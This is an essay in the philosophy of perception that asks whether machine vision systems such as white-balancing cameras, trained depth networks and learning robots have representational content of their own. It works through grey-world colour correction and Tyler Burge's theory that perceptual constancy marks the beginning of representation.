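# Whether machine vision systems have representational content of their own

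## The question: when is a visual state right or wrong in itself?

Representational content is what a state presents as being the case, for instance that a wall is red or that a cup is forty centimetres away. A state with content is right or wrong depending on whether the world is as the state presents it. Philosophers developed this idea for thoughts, sentences and human perception. Engineers use much the same vocabulary for machine vision when they speak of a network's representation of depth or a camera's estimate of the light in a room. Philosophers disagree about whether the internal states of such machines are accurate or inaccurate in their own right, or only because people design, read and use them.

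This section compares a thermometer, a photograph and a person looking at a table. Suppose the thermometer reads 18 °C in a room at 21 °C. The reading is wrong by the scale on the glass, but the liquid has expanded exactly as far as physics requires. If the maker had printed the marks a little lower, the same column height would give a correct reading. The standard for a correct reading comes from the maker and whoever reads the scale.

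A photograph shows whoever stood in front of the lens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which the sitter, Judy, has an identical twin called Trudy. The picture resembles both twins equally, but it is a picture of Judy because of the part she played in producing it. If someone files it under Trudy's name, the label is wrong, but it is hard to find an error in the photograph itself.

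The person seems to be different. When someone walks round a square table, the image on the retina changes with every step and is usually not square, but the person still sees one square table. If the table is really a trapezoid that only looks square from the doorway, someone standing there sees it wrongly. Their experience is mistaken even if nobody consults a printed scale or interprets it from outside.

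### Content and accuracy conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes two everyday uses of the word "content": the things inside a container, such as a bucket, and what something conveys, as the stories in a newspaper do. Most philosophers of perception mean the second, and many of them explain it in terms of accuracy conditions, which are how the world must be for the state to be accurate. Suppose you look into a mirror without noticing it and seem to see a red fish in front of you, when the fish is behind you. Your experience is accurate only if there is a red fish in front of you, and since there is none, it is inaccurate.

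Something can mislead people without being inaccurate. A car in the driveway may lead you to think that your neighbour is at home when she has gone out on foot, but the car is not inaccurate. The same holds for natural signs. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of a fossil of a dinosaur's thigh bone. The fossil's size and shape carry information about the bone because the bone caused them, so the fossil cannot indicate a larger bone than the one that made it. A palaeontologist who takes some of the surrounding rock for fossil may form a false belief about the animal, but the mistake is the palaeontologist's. Every camera image is likewise an effect of a scene, and a causal link to the world is not enough on its own to make a state accurate or inaccurate.

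A minority of philosophers deny that even human experience has accuracy conditions. Charles Travis holds that seeing merely presents a piece of the environment. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, you may judge that they are lovers. You can be wrong about that, but on Travis's view the error lies in your judgment, not in your seeing. Anyone who agrees with Travis would have to look for a machine's errors in whatever it does later that resembles judging, rather than in its visual states.

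### Derived and underived content

Content is derived when a thing has it only because something else that already has content interprets, stipulates or uses the thing in that way. Adams and Maher quote the philosopher John Haugeland's standard example, a secret signal that two people have explicitly agreed on. For instance, they might agree that a lit lamp in a window means the house is empty. The lamp then has content, and it is wrong if it burns while someone is at home, but only because of the agreement. The percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction get their content in the same way, from conventions that a whole society shares.

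Haugeland compares derived content to the image in a photocopy. A photocopy may copy another photocopy, but the chain has to start with something that is not a copy. He argues that some content must likewise be underived, meaning that its bearer does not inherit it from anything else that has content. The usual candidates are human thoughts and perceptions.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality* (the philosophers' word for "aboutness"), use a drinks machine as an example of derived content. The machine contains a device that enters a certain physical state when it accepts an American quarter. A worthless slug sometimes produces the same state, and we call that an error. The owners then ship the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as the American coin. The mechanism works exactly as before, but now the balboa is the right coin and the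 American quarter counts as a slug. The owners' intentions have changed, and on the usual view of such devices, those intentions alone determine which of its states are correct and which are mistakes.

Many authors call underived content "original" or "intrinsic". "Intrinsic" can mislead because it suggests a property that a thing would keep if everything around it changed, such as its mass. Underived content may depend on a thing's surroundings. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists theories that explain such content by relations between an internal state and the world: that the state varied with some condition while the creature was learning, that its biological function is to occur when the condition holds, or that laws of nature connect it with the property in question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* describes the philosopher's anti-individualism,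 the view that what most mental states represent depends partly on matters outside the individual. On this view, two people could be physically indistinguishable and yet only one of them have thoughts about water, because only one has the right links to water. Dennett and Haugeland still count Burge among the believers in original content, and rightly, since a link to water has no content from which the thought's content could be derived.

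Content is derived only if explaining it requires appeal to something that already has content, such as an engineer's intention or a user's reading of the output. Dependence on surroundings or training data therefore doesn't by itself make a machine's content derived. Human perception depends on its surroundings and history too. Defenders of causal theories accept that if someone built a robot that really thought, purely physical conditions would give some of its parts underived content.

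### One image, many scenes

Vision starts from the proximal stimulus, the pattern at the sensor, on the retina or the camera chip. A seeing creature usually needs information about distal properties, which are properties of things in the world, such as their real size, shape or surface colour.

The proximal stimulus does not determine the distal property, because many different distal scenes can produce the same stimulus. This is called underdetermination. In a simple camera, the height of an image equals the height of the object divided by its distance from the lens, times the distance from lens to chip. If the chip is 5 mm behind the lens, a 1 m object at 10 m, a 2 m object at 20 m and a 3 m object at 30 m all produce images half a millimetre tall.

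People can also use the angle between their eyes as they fixate on a thing and the change of focus in their lenses, as *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects*, a study of human vision, mentions. A network that receives a single photograph has neither. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent networks that estimate distances in metres from one image. They point out that a blank wall can look the same in a photograph whether the camera was 1 m or 5 m from it. On 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes, they counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its measured pixels received a distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. Even the best set-up failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven collections. In 78.8% of all the failures, the network had the layout of the scene right and only the overall scale wrong,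 and scale is also what the image leaves open in the case of the 1 m and 2 m objects. For 10 of the 11 networks, the average scale error was smaller when a table had objects on it than when the same table was empty, which suggests that the objects supplied extra cues.

Most images are much less ambiguous in practice than in principle, though some are nearly as ambiguous. Real scenes are far more regular than the geometry requires, and a system that relies on these regularities will usually be right.

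Perceptual constancy is a stable response to one distal property while the proximal stimulus varies, and it is one way of overcoming underdetermination. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives everyday examples. Two telephone poles look the same size when one is 1 m away and the other 100 m, although the nearer one takes up far more of the retina. A penny seen at a slant looks round, although its image is an ellipse. An unpainted cup half in shadow looks the same colour all over, although the shadowed half sends much less light to the eye.

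Cohen also warns against taking "stable" too strictly. You can see where the shadow falls on the cup, so your response to the two halves must differ somehow. Cohen cites an experiment in which Arend and Reeves asked people to adjust a coloured patch to match another patch under a different light. People made large changes when told to match hue and saturation, but the same people made very small ones when told to make the patches look as if they came from the same piece of paper. So the same viewer can have one response to a surface that holds steady and another that changes with the light. Cohen concludes that nobody yet has a fully general account of which similarities a case of constancy requires. The rough definition is still enough for the question about machines, and a machine can meet it because it does not mention a mind or an experience. Whether meeting it is enough for content is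 disputed, though Burge thinks that it is in animals.

### Representing, having a mind and being conscious

People who ask whether a machine "really sees" often fail to separate three questions: whether any of its states represents something, whether those states are mental, and whether they are conscious, so that there is something it is like to be in them.

Something can represent without having a mind. Maps represent streets and petrol gauges represent petrol, and nobody thinks that they have minds. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, are about something. Speaks replies that this claim, true or not, is substantive, because nothing in the meaning of "about" ties it to minds. The best defence of Brentano restricts his claim to underived content, but the restricted claim needs an argument.

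Pain may be an example of the opposite kind. Adams and Maher imagine a man hunting scorpions in the desert who pounces on a plastic one and then, giving up, sits down on a real one. His visual experience was inaccurate. His pain is as mental and as conscious as anything could be, but they find no sense in calling it accurate or inaccurate. (Speaks is less sure, since a pain is felt in some part of the body and might be about that part.)

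Representation can also occur without consciousness in ordinary human vision. According to the long-dominant view in vision science, the mechanisms behind constancy are automatic and unconscious, and people do not work out the shape of a table by reasoning about trapezoids. But philosophers who write about the contents of experience usually define experience as conscious, so their conclusions do not apply directly to machines.

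The question here is about representation. Even if a network's internal state can be wrong about how far away a wall is, the network may not have a mind or feel anything. And a network's lack of a mind doesn't prove that its states have no content of their own, unless only minds have such content.

### Three machines

The main theories of content have different implications for three kinds of machine. The simplest is a white-balancing camera, which corrects the colours in a picture by a fixed rule about the average colour of a scene, so that a white shirt still looks white under a yellowish bulb. The camera's designers chose the rule, and taking pictures doesn't change it.

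The next case is a trained network, such as the depth estimators that Jiang and colleagues tested. No engineer writes down its rule. The network is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, write the result as D = f<sub>θ</sub>(I), where the formula f, with weights θ, turns an image I into a map D that gives a distance for every pixel. In the most direct form of training, engineers collect photographs along with distances measured in the same scenes by a laser scanner or depth camera. A second formula, the loss, reduces the mismatch between the network's distances and the measured ones to a single number. A simple loss is the average absolute difference, so a pixel with an output of 4 m and a measured distance of 5 m adds 1 m to the total before averaging.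 An algorithm then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of images. Over many rounds, the network learns to use cues such as perspective, shading and the way near things cover far ones. The engineers then freeze the weights, after which a wrong distance has no effect on the network that produced it.

The remaining case is a learning robot, which acts on its visual estimates and adjusts them after its own failures. Working systems already come close to this. *FAR (2026)* demonstrates a robot whose gripper pushes a can away instead of grasping it. The system traces the failure to the moment of contact, updates its policy (the learned rule that selects its movements) and grasps the can on the second attempt. *F4R (2026)* describes a slower cycle. A software agent diagnoses the real robot's failures, the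 policy trains further in simulated reconstructions of them, and any failures that remain after redeployment are used in the next round. Both systems change the policy, and a policy can improve at grasping cans without any estimate of the can's position becoming more accurate.

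## How a camera keeps colours constant

A white-balancing camera is easy to understand completely because its whole rule for adjusting colour takes a few lines of code. It also meets the rough definition of perceptual constancy, since a surface usually comes out nearly the same colour in its images under different lamps.

### The grey-world rule

A colour camera measures light in red, green and blue channels. To a good approximation, the reading in each channel is the lamp's strength in that channel times the surface's reflectance, the fraction of that light the surface reflects. A surface that reflects 60% of the red light from a lamp with a red strength of 1.4 gives a red reading of 0.84, and so does a surface that reflects 84% of the red light from a lamp with a red strength of 1.0. The camera records only the product, so a single reading is not enough to work out either the lamp's strength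 or the surface's reflectance.

The grey-world rule gets round this by assuming that, averaged over everything in view, surfaces reflect red, green and blue equally. If that is true, the average surface is grey, and any colour in the average reading must come from the lamp. In libcamera's *awb grey* (2024), a file from an open-source library that runs cameras on Linux, the calculation takes three lines. The red multiplier, which engineers call a gain, is the average green reading divided by the average red. The blue gain is the average green reading divided by the average blue, and green stays as it is.

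Suppose a warm lamp lights a room whose surfaces reflect, on average, 40% of the light in every channel. One reddish patch reflects 60% of the red light and 20% of the green and blue.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectance of the patch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strength of the lamp | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reading from the patch | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average reading from the scene | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
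| Gain | 0.714 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrected reading from the patch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row equals the first, so the picture shows the patch as it would look in white light.

The correction works in the same way under any lamp. Suppose the lamp's strengths are L<sub>R</sub>, L<sub>G</sub> and L<sub>B</sub>, and the average reflectance is a in every channel. The average red reading is a × L<sub>R</sub> and the average green reading is a × L<sub>G</sub>, so the red gain that makes them equal is L<sub>G</sub>/L<sub>R</sub>. A patch with red reflectance r has a red reading of r × L<sub>R</sub>, which the gain changes to r × L<sub>G</sub>. Blue works in the same way. L<sub>G</sub> now multiplies all three channels, so it changes the brightness of the picture but not its colours.

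The rule needs no information about what is in the scene. According to libcamera's documentation, the gains depend only on the three averages. The software also estimates the lamp's colour temperature, a measure of how yellowish or bluish its light is, but does not use this estimate to set the gains.

### When the average is not grey

Now suppose a wall with the same reflectance as the patch fills the frame, in white light with a strength of 1 in each channel. Every reading is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and so is the average. The red gain is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or 0.333, and the other gains are 1. The red wall comes out as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), a dark grey. The camera has applied its rule correctly, but the assumption behind the rule is false for this scene.

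Milder failures are common. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, applies the rule to a small picture under a warm tungsten light. The average pixel error falls by only about 60%, because a coloured circle takes up much of the scene and the scene's average colour is not quite neutral. According to the textbook, this is why real cameras often combine the rule with other cues, such as a patch known to be white or a setting the user picks.

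The algebra also shows that when the average surface is not grey, the rule gets each channel of the corrected picture wrong by a fixed factor, the average green reflectance divided by the average reflectance in that channel. Suppose a room full of red furniture has average reflectances of 0.6 in red, 0.3 in green and 0.3 in blue, and contains a sheet of white paper that reflects 80% of the light in every channel. The red factor is 0.3 divided by 0.6, so the paper comes out as (0.4, 0.8, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), a pale blue-green. The factor does not depend on the lamp, so the paper has the same tint in daylight, under a warm bulb and under any other lamp.

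The camera's response to the paper therefore stays perfectly constant as the light changes, but it is always wrong. If someone carries the paper into a room whose colours average to grey, it comes out white, even under the same lamp. So a system's response can be constant without being accurate, and it can stay constant when the lamp changes but not when the surroundings do. A theory on which constancy is enough for content has to specify which changes the response must remain constant under.

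### An error about the wall or a disliked picture?

Has the camera got the wall wrong, or has it only produced a picture that people dislike?

There is a good case for the first answer. On the grey-world assumption, the gains amount to an estimate of the lamp's colour. A red gain of 0.333 fits a lamp with three times as much red as green, but the actual lamp was white. Engineers measure such mistakes as the angle between the estimated and true lamp colours, each treated as an arrow in a space with red, green and blue axes. For the red wall, the angle is about 29.5°. It depends on the lamp and the estimate, not on anyone's taste.

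Cohen argues in *Color Constancy as Counterfactual* that philosophers who call every failure of constancy a misperception have already assumed that a thing's colour does not depend on the light. If colour does depend on the light, a thing that looks different under a new lamp may look as it should. This objection has force for a wall under a yellow bulb, but much less for the wall in this example, because the light is white, and in white light the wall is red on either view. So if the camera's output is about the wall's colour at all, it is wrong.

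The first evidence for the second answer is that commercial white balance often aims at a pleasing look instead of neutral colour, as Zhao, Afifi and Brown (2025) explain in *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences*. Human eyes adapt only partly to coloured light, so a picture can look unnatural if software removes all the colour of the lighting. Camera makers also like their pictures to have a recognisable style. For *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, Afifi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a photographer to choose the correction that made each of 3,224 scenes look right. Twenty people then compared the photographer's versions with versions corrected by the measured colour of the light. They chose the photographer's version as more natural in 71.95% of trials, although it counts as an error when judged against the measured colour.

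Zhao and colleagues built a small network, with 539 weights, that takes a neutral estimate of the lamp's colour and shifts it towards the camera maker's preferred look. A warm tint in the final picture, which would otherwise be a fault, is intended when this network is used. The drinks machine shipped to Panama is a close parallel, because new intentions changed what counted as a mistake there too. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes photo software that lets the user choose between a neutral correction and one biased towards a preferred look.

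The 29.5° angle is a real mismatch between a number in the camera and a fact about the room. A thermometer's wrong reading is the same kind of mismatch, and people set the standard that makes it wrong. To show that the camera is wrong in its own right, someone would have to explain why its output ought to match the lamp or the wall without appealing to what engineers and buyers want, and the arithmetic of white balance provides no such explanation.

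### The same assumption in human vision

Vision scientists have used the grey-world assumption too. *A spatial processor model for object colour perception* (Buchsbaum 1980) offers a mathematical theory of how people see stable colours. On this theory, the visual system implicitly estimates the light from the whole visual field, then uses the estimate to work out the reflectance of each part. According to Cohen, the key assumption is that the middle lightness value in a scene belongs to a mid-grey surface. Burge calls law-like transitions of this kind, which favour some possible causes of an image over others, "formation principles". Other theories make different assumptions, such as that the lightest surface in view is white.

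To test such theories, researchers need to measure how constant human colour vision is. The main method is asymmetric matching, in which a viewer adjusts a patch under one light to match a patch under another, as in Arend and Reeves's experiment. Suppose the fixed patch is the reddish paper from the table, in white light, so that it sends 0.6 units of red to the eye. The adjustable patch is under the warm lamp, where the same paper would send 0.84. A viewer with no constancy sets the patch to 0.6, copying the light itself. A viewer with perfect constancy sets it to 0.84, and a setting of 0.72, halfway between, counts as 50% constancy. (Actual studies do this calculation with all the dimensions of colour at once.)

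Colour constancy scores vary widely with the set-up. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, review studies that used flat patches on a monitor and found constancy of only about 20%, and others with richer displays or different tasks that reached 80% or more. For a test closer to everyday life, they asked sixteen people each to bring in a familiar coloured object, such as a sweater, which the experimenters took away. The participants then picked the best match from memory among 1,600 coloured chips, in rooms lit by plain daylight or by daylight through one of four coloured filters. On a scale of 40 hues, they chose exactly the right hue in 35% of cases and were at most one step off in 95%. The low scores on monitors probably have more to do with how few cues a monitor offers than with any weakness in human vision.

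Asymmetric matching is limited because it compares a viewer's responses under two lights with each other, and not with the surface. The grey-world camera in the red room would score 100%, even though it tints the white paper blue-green, because the tint is the same under both lamps.

People seem to rely on something like the scene's average colour. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) reports a virtual reality experiment in which people memorised a grey lizard in neutral light. The light then changed colour, and after a minute they had to find the same lizard among five. Choosing the lizard with the original reflectance counted as 100% constancy, and choosing the one that sent the original light to the eye counted as 0%. When the experimenters recoloured the surroundings so that the scene's average no longer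 shifted with the light, constancy fell by about 75 percentage points in an office scene and 67 in a landscape. When they adjusted the average by adding coloured objects instead, it fell by only 21 and 11 points. Placing the lizard on a surface whose colour stayed fixed, which removed the cue from its immediate surroundings, lowered constancy by 24 and 14 points.

If people relied only on the plain average, the two ways of shifting it should have had more similar effects. They apparently combine it with other cues. Still, part of human colour vision may fail for much the same reason as the camera, so the simplicity of the camera's rule is a weak reason to deny that its states have content of their own.

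### Learned white balance

Newer methods replace the fixed assumption with patterns drawn from data. Another algorithm in libcamera does this to a modest extent. It uses the likelihood of each kind of light at the measured brightness, since a very bright scene is probably outdoors. *RL-AWB* (2026) keeps a statistical rule for night scenes but uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to choose the rule's settings.

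Afifi and colleagues train a network of about 5,000 weights to estimate the lamp's colour. Its main input is a histogram of how often each combination of red-to-green and blue-to-green ratios occurs in the image. It also receives the time of day, worked out from the phone's clock and location, the exposure settings, whether the flash fired and how noisy the image is. It outputs the lamp's red-to-green and blue-to-green ratios, and the camera then scales the channels as it does under the grey-world rule.

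The researchers photographed each scene twice, once with a colour chart and once without, to get the correct lamp colours for training. The chart's grey patches reflect all colours equally, so they show the colour of the lamp. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the angle between its estimate and the colour measured from the chart. On 400 new photographs, the network's average error was 1.84°, compared with 6.23° for the grey-world rule. However, its worst error was 35.42°, larger than the rule's worst of 28.09°.

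Some of the information comes from outside the picture's colours. When the researchers gave the network only the time of day and the noise measurements for a separate set of photographs, without the histogram, its average error was still only 2.37°. They measured noise in each colour channel, so it may carry some information about colour too. Such information could help with the red wall, because outdoors at noon, light with three times as much red as green is very unlikely, whatever the average colour of the frame.

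The researchers also trained a second network of the same design, using the photographer's choices as targets instead of the chart's measurements. An estimate that departs from the lamp's true colour towards the photographer's choice is an error for the first network but a success for the second. The comparison with the drinks machine is weaker here, because that machine was physically the same in both countries, while training on different targets gave the two networks different weights. The researchers chose both sets of targets, but their choice changed what each network responds to.

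### What an animal has and the camera lacks

Goldfish, honeybees and human infants between 9 and 20 weeks old all appear to have colour constancy, according to Cohen's survey of the research. So some creatures that see lack general intelligence, as the camera does. The camera differs from everything that sees in other ways, and philosophers disagree about which of these differences, if any, matters for content.

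An animal uses its estimate to guide its actions. A bee that has found nectar in a yellow flower can look for the same yellow when a cloud changes the light. Cohen argues that effective action would be impossible if perception did not show what stays stable in the world. The camera's gains change a picture, and sometimes a later step of colour processing inside the camera, but the camera does not approach or avoid anything because of them.

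An animal can also correct some of its errors. A bee that lands on the wrong flower gets no nectar and may choose differently next time. But if a photographer deletes the picture of the grey wall, the camera still applies the same gains to the next picture of the wall. Afifi and colleagues' network doesn't correct itself either. Sensors in different phone models respond differently to the same light, so engineers have to retrain the network or calibrate the new sensor to the old one before the network can work well on a different model.

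Finally, natural selection shaped animals' colour vision, whereas programmers put the grey-world rule in the camera. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe biological vision as a product of evolution, suited to tasks that helped our ancestors survive. Animals whose vision served them badly tended to leave fewer descendants, without anyone having to decide what their eyes were for.

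## The view that constancy marks the beginning of representation

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that representation begins in nature with perceptual constancy. In his view, a plant that turns towards the light senses it but represents nothing, whereas a bee that recognises the same yellow in sun and shade represents a colour, and its state can be right or wrong. Burge set out the theory in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and developed it in *Perception* (2022), which calls perception the most primitive type of representational mind. The white-balancing camera also keeps colours constant, so the theory seems to offer a quick argument that a machine's states can be accurate or inaccurate in their own right.

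### Registration and perception

Burge starts with states that he thinks have no content. A state registers information when it correlates with some condition, usually because the condition causes it, and often because the correlation serves a biological function. In *Origins of Perception*, Burge (2010; translated into Portuguese by Barcellos, 2026) gives the examples of plants that respond to light, single-celled paramecia that respond to chemicals, and water pumps that respond to the level of a liquid. Many scientists call such states representations, and someone generous enough with the word could describe DNA as a more or less accurate representation of the organism that grows from it. Burge doesn't object to the word, but he thinks it adds nothing to an explanation that already mentions the causes, correlations and functions.

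Registration can support impressive behaviour. An animal can reach a light by comparing the stimulation on its left and right sides and turning towards the stronger. Salmon find their spawning grounds by following chemical traces over thousands of miles of ocean. Some animals also keep a running total of their own movements. If the total is accurate, an animal that has walked 30 paces east and 40 paces north can go straight home, 50 paces about 37° west of south. In some species, the only inputs to this total are the energy spent on each step and the strain on the joints in each turn. Burge concludes that such an animal has states that correlate with the distance and direction of its home, but that it represents neither. So a machine does not qualify as a perceiver just because its processing is complicated or because it can navigate.

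Perception requires processing in which formation principles favour some possible causes of an image over others. For example, a grey card in bright light can send as much light to the eye as a white card in dim light. *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, uses the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory as an illustration. According to this theory, the visual system treats the surface that sends the most light as white and grades the others against it. This rule usually gives the right answer, but it makes a grey card look white if that card is the lightest in view.

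Burge does not think that the perceiver knows such principles or that the visual system contains a statement of them. According to Begby's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that a visual system no more represents its formation principles than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. A camera's failure to represent the grey-world assumption therefore does not distinguish it from a bee.

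These transitions result in what Burge calls objectification, the separation of what belongs to the world from what is local to the perceiver. When a penny turns, the ellipse on the retina changes with the angle of view, and a system with shape constancy distinguishes this change from a change in the penny's own shape. Burge holds that constancies carry out this separation and need no concepts or beliefs, and he credits bees and spiders with them. Even in human vision, the earliest stages only register. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, says that the states at these stages correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, but have no accuracy conditions as part of their nature.

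### The argument from vision science

Burge's reason for thinking that constancies bring accuracy conditions with them comes from the way scientists explain vision. The argument has four steps.

1. Vision science explains how people and animals come to perceive things accurately, and under what conditions they fall into illusions.
2. These explanations cannot do without states that have accuracy conditions.
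3. A successful science is the best guide to what kinds of state exist.
4. So perceptual states really have accuracy conditions, whether or not anyone finds it convenient to describe them that way.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Once a biologist has described which chemicals reach a paramecium and how its body reacts, adding the word "accurate" explains nothing more. An illusion seems different. If someone sees a grey card as white, the psychologist wants to know why the person's state presents the card as white when it isn't, and asking this already involves comparing the state with the card. Burge thinks vision science consists largely of such questions.

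The argument also explains why Burge sees no need to reduce representation to something else. In the 1980s and 1990s, several philosophers tried to show how representation could arise from information, causes or biological functions. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge says that these projects rested on a prejudice that psychological terms are suspect until someone translates them into physics, chemistry or biology. He replies that a term is legitimate in science if it helps to explain things, and that vision science has been rigorous and successful since the 1970s. He does not rule out a reduction in principle, but he finds talk of information too unspecific and thinks that descriptions of nerve cells alone leave out the wider environment. He also denies that biological usefulness can amount to accuracy, because the job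 of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

Burge's theory is harder to apply to machines than a reductive theory, which would list physical or historical conditions that engineers could check. Burge asks whether the best explanation of a state needs accuracy conditions, and there is no established science of perception for machines, as there is for animals, that could answer this.

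### Does the camera qualify?

According to Adams and Maher, Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* calls the presence of constancies in a sensory system "necessary and sufficient" for the system to be perceptual. Taken literally, this seems to make the camera a perceptual system. The colours in its images stay nearly the same under different lamps because it favours one possible cause of its readings, a coloured lamp, over others, such as a coloured room. The camera's likeness to human vision is not a coincidence. Ganson and colleagues point out that the approach to human vision on which Burge relies began in machine vision, where researchers wanted accurate descriptions of the surroundings so that a robot could work properly.

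But in *Origins of Perception*, Burge says that the sufficiency of constancies is trivial. A *perceptual* constancy is by definition a capacity of perception, so any system that has one perceives. The substantial claim is that nothing perceives without constancies, which he offers as a conjecture about actual perceivers. The camera is therefore not a counterexample to his theory, but nobody can use the sufficiency claim to find out whether a new kind of system perceives, because they would first have to know whether its stable responses are perceptual.

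Burge declines to give a general account of how to tell perceptual constancies from mere sensing, but he does describe a difference. All sensory systems ignore noise and tolerate some variation in what reaches them. In his view, perceptual constancies differ because their processing is organised around specific features of the environment, such as shape or distance, whereas mere sensing relies on generalised weighting and averaging. This distinction does not clearly exclude the grey-world camera, which works from averages alone but compensates for one specific thing, the colour of the lamp. Buchsbaum's theory explains human colour constancy by a similar averaging, and if that theory were even partly right, averaging could not by itself show that a system merely senses.

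The test of explanatory need doesn't clearly exclude the camera either. An engineer can use the readings and gains alone to explain why the red wall came out grey. But to explain why the same rule works well in most rooms, the engineer has to mention real lamps and surfaces and count some outputs as correct. A physiologist could likewise trace a person's illusion from cell to cell without mentioning accuracy, while a psychologist would ask why vision is usually accurate. Burge needs a reason to say that the psychologist's question is about the person but the engineer's is about what customers want.

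It is hard to find a direct statement by Burge on whether a camera or a robot could perceive. He mentions simpler artefacts, such as water pumps, which register information. Philosophers have credited thermostats with representations, but according to passages that Begby cites in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accuracy conditions for such states are "trivial" and explain nothing. The interview mentions computers only as tools that helped vision science to advance. These examples don't settle whether a camera or a robot could perceive, because an ordinary pump or thermostat has nothing like colour constancy.

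### Individuals, histories and biological functions

Some of Burge's other commitments are more useful here, including his view that perception belongs to individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, all perception must occur in an individual's psychology, and normally at least some perceptions must belong to the individual and not just to one of its subsystems. Burge connects this with action by the whole animal, such as eating, navigating or mating. If perception requires an individual that acts in such ways, the camera does not perceive, even if it achieves colour constancy.

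The learning robot is a harder case. When the robot in *FAR* tries again after failing to grasp a can, the machine as a whole is doing something, and what its sensors detect affects whether it succeeds. People chose its task, but they also choose tasks for sheepdogs. The robot may still lack a psychology, and for Burge this would mean that it does not perceive. In RuCCS's *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies* (2017), the abstract of a talk published by Rutgers University's cognitive science centre, he places the border between sensing and perceiving at the border of the mental. We earlier separated whether a state represents from whether it is mental, but on Burge's theory a machine that perceives has a mind, if only a very primitive one. Anyone who finds that absurd will want to deny that the robot perceives.

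Burge is also committed to anti-individualism, according to which a perceptual state represents what it does partly because of past causal relations with the environment, either in the individual's own learning or in the evolution of a system it inherited. The grey-world rule has neither kind of history, because programmers wrote it. The learning robot has some history of the right kind, since its encounters with cans changed how it reaches for them. The trained depth network falls between the two. Distances measured in real scenes shaped its weights, but other devices made the measurements and the network never acted in those scenes. Burge's general formula doesn't settle whether this kind of training counts as a learning history.

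A stricter condition would exclude all three machines. As Ganson and colleagues summarise him, Burge counts something as a sensory state, and therefore as a perceptual state, only if it belongs to a capacity that serves a biological function in an entity capable of behaviour. If "biological" means what it usually means, no present-day robot has perceptual states, and the question of constancy never arises. Yet Burge also holds that biological function cannot explain accuracy. A robot could have the same visual processing as a bee, the same success at finding flowers and the same illusions. If it lacked content only because it had no biological functions, the difference in content between it and the bee would come from something that, in Burge's own view, does not make states accurate or inaccurate. The robot may lack content, but that conclusion needs an argument that the theory of constancy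 does not provide.

### Constancies and assumptions about the world

Ganson and colleagues argue that even in animals, constancy does not go together with the kind of processing that Burge associates with perception. Their first example is distance. When you look at something nearby, your eyes turn inwards until both point at it. Suppose your eyes are 6 cm apart and the thing is straight ahead. If θ is the angle between the two lines of sight, the distance in centimetres is 3/tan(θ/2). An angle of 8.6° means that the thing is about 40 cm away. (At 6 m the angle is only 0.57° and at 7 m it is 0.49°, so it is easy to see why the method is little use beyond about 6 m.)

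Burge and his critics agree that using the angles of the eyes to determine distance is a clear case of perception. But given those angles, the distance of the point the eyes are aimed at follows by geometry, without any assumption about which scenes are likely. Burge answers that the geometry cannot guarantee that anything is at that point. His critics reply that whether something is there is a different question from how far away the point is, and they seem to be right.

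Ganson and colleagues also deny that seeing distance involves a constancy in the psychologists' sense. Burge says it does, because a red circle, a blue square and a moving black body can all look equally far away although they stimulate the eye very differently. Ganson and colleagues think this applies the term too broadly. In lightness constancy, the visual system has to separate the effects of two things on the light reaching the eye, the strength of the illumination and the reflectance of the surface. They find no comparable mixture for distance. And if every stable response under changing stimulation is a constancy, then so is the ability to go on tasting juniper in a gin as it is slightly diluted. Burge regards taste and smell as largely a matter of registration, so he needs a stricter definition.

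Their next example is a constancy that requires no assumptions about the scene. A fruit fly turns to follow movement in its surroundings. Its own turning also makes the image slide across its eyes, and if it reacted to that as well, it would never stop correcting itself. The fly can solve this by subtracting its own turn. If it turns 10° to the left and the image slides 12° to the right, the surroundings must have moved the other 2°. Signals from the fly's own movement system can supply the size of the turn, so the fly doesn't have to guess it. Burge says similar cases involve "computation without representation", which commits him to saying that some constancies of direction are not genuine constancies. Ganson and colleagues call this ad hoc. The comparison with the camera is also awkward for him, because the camera does have to go beyond its data. If content depends on overcoming underdetermination,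 the camera's grey-world rule has a better claim to it than the fly's subtraction.

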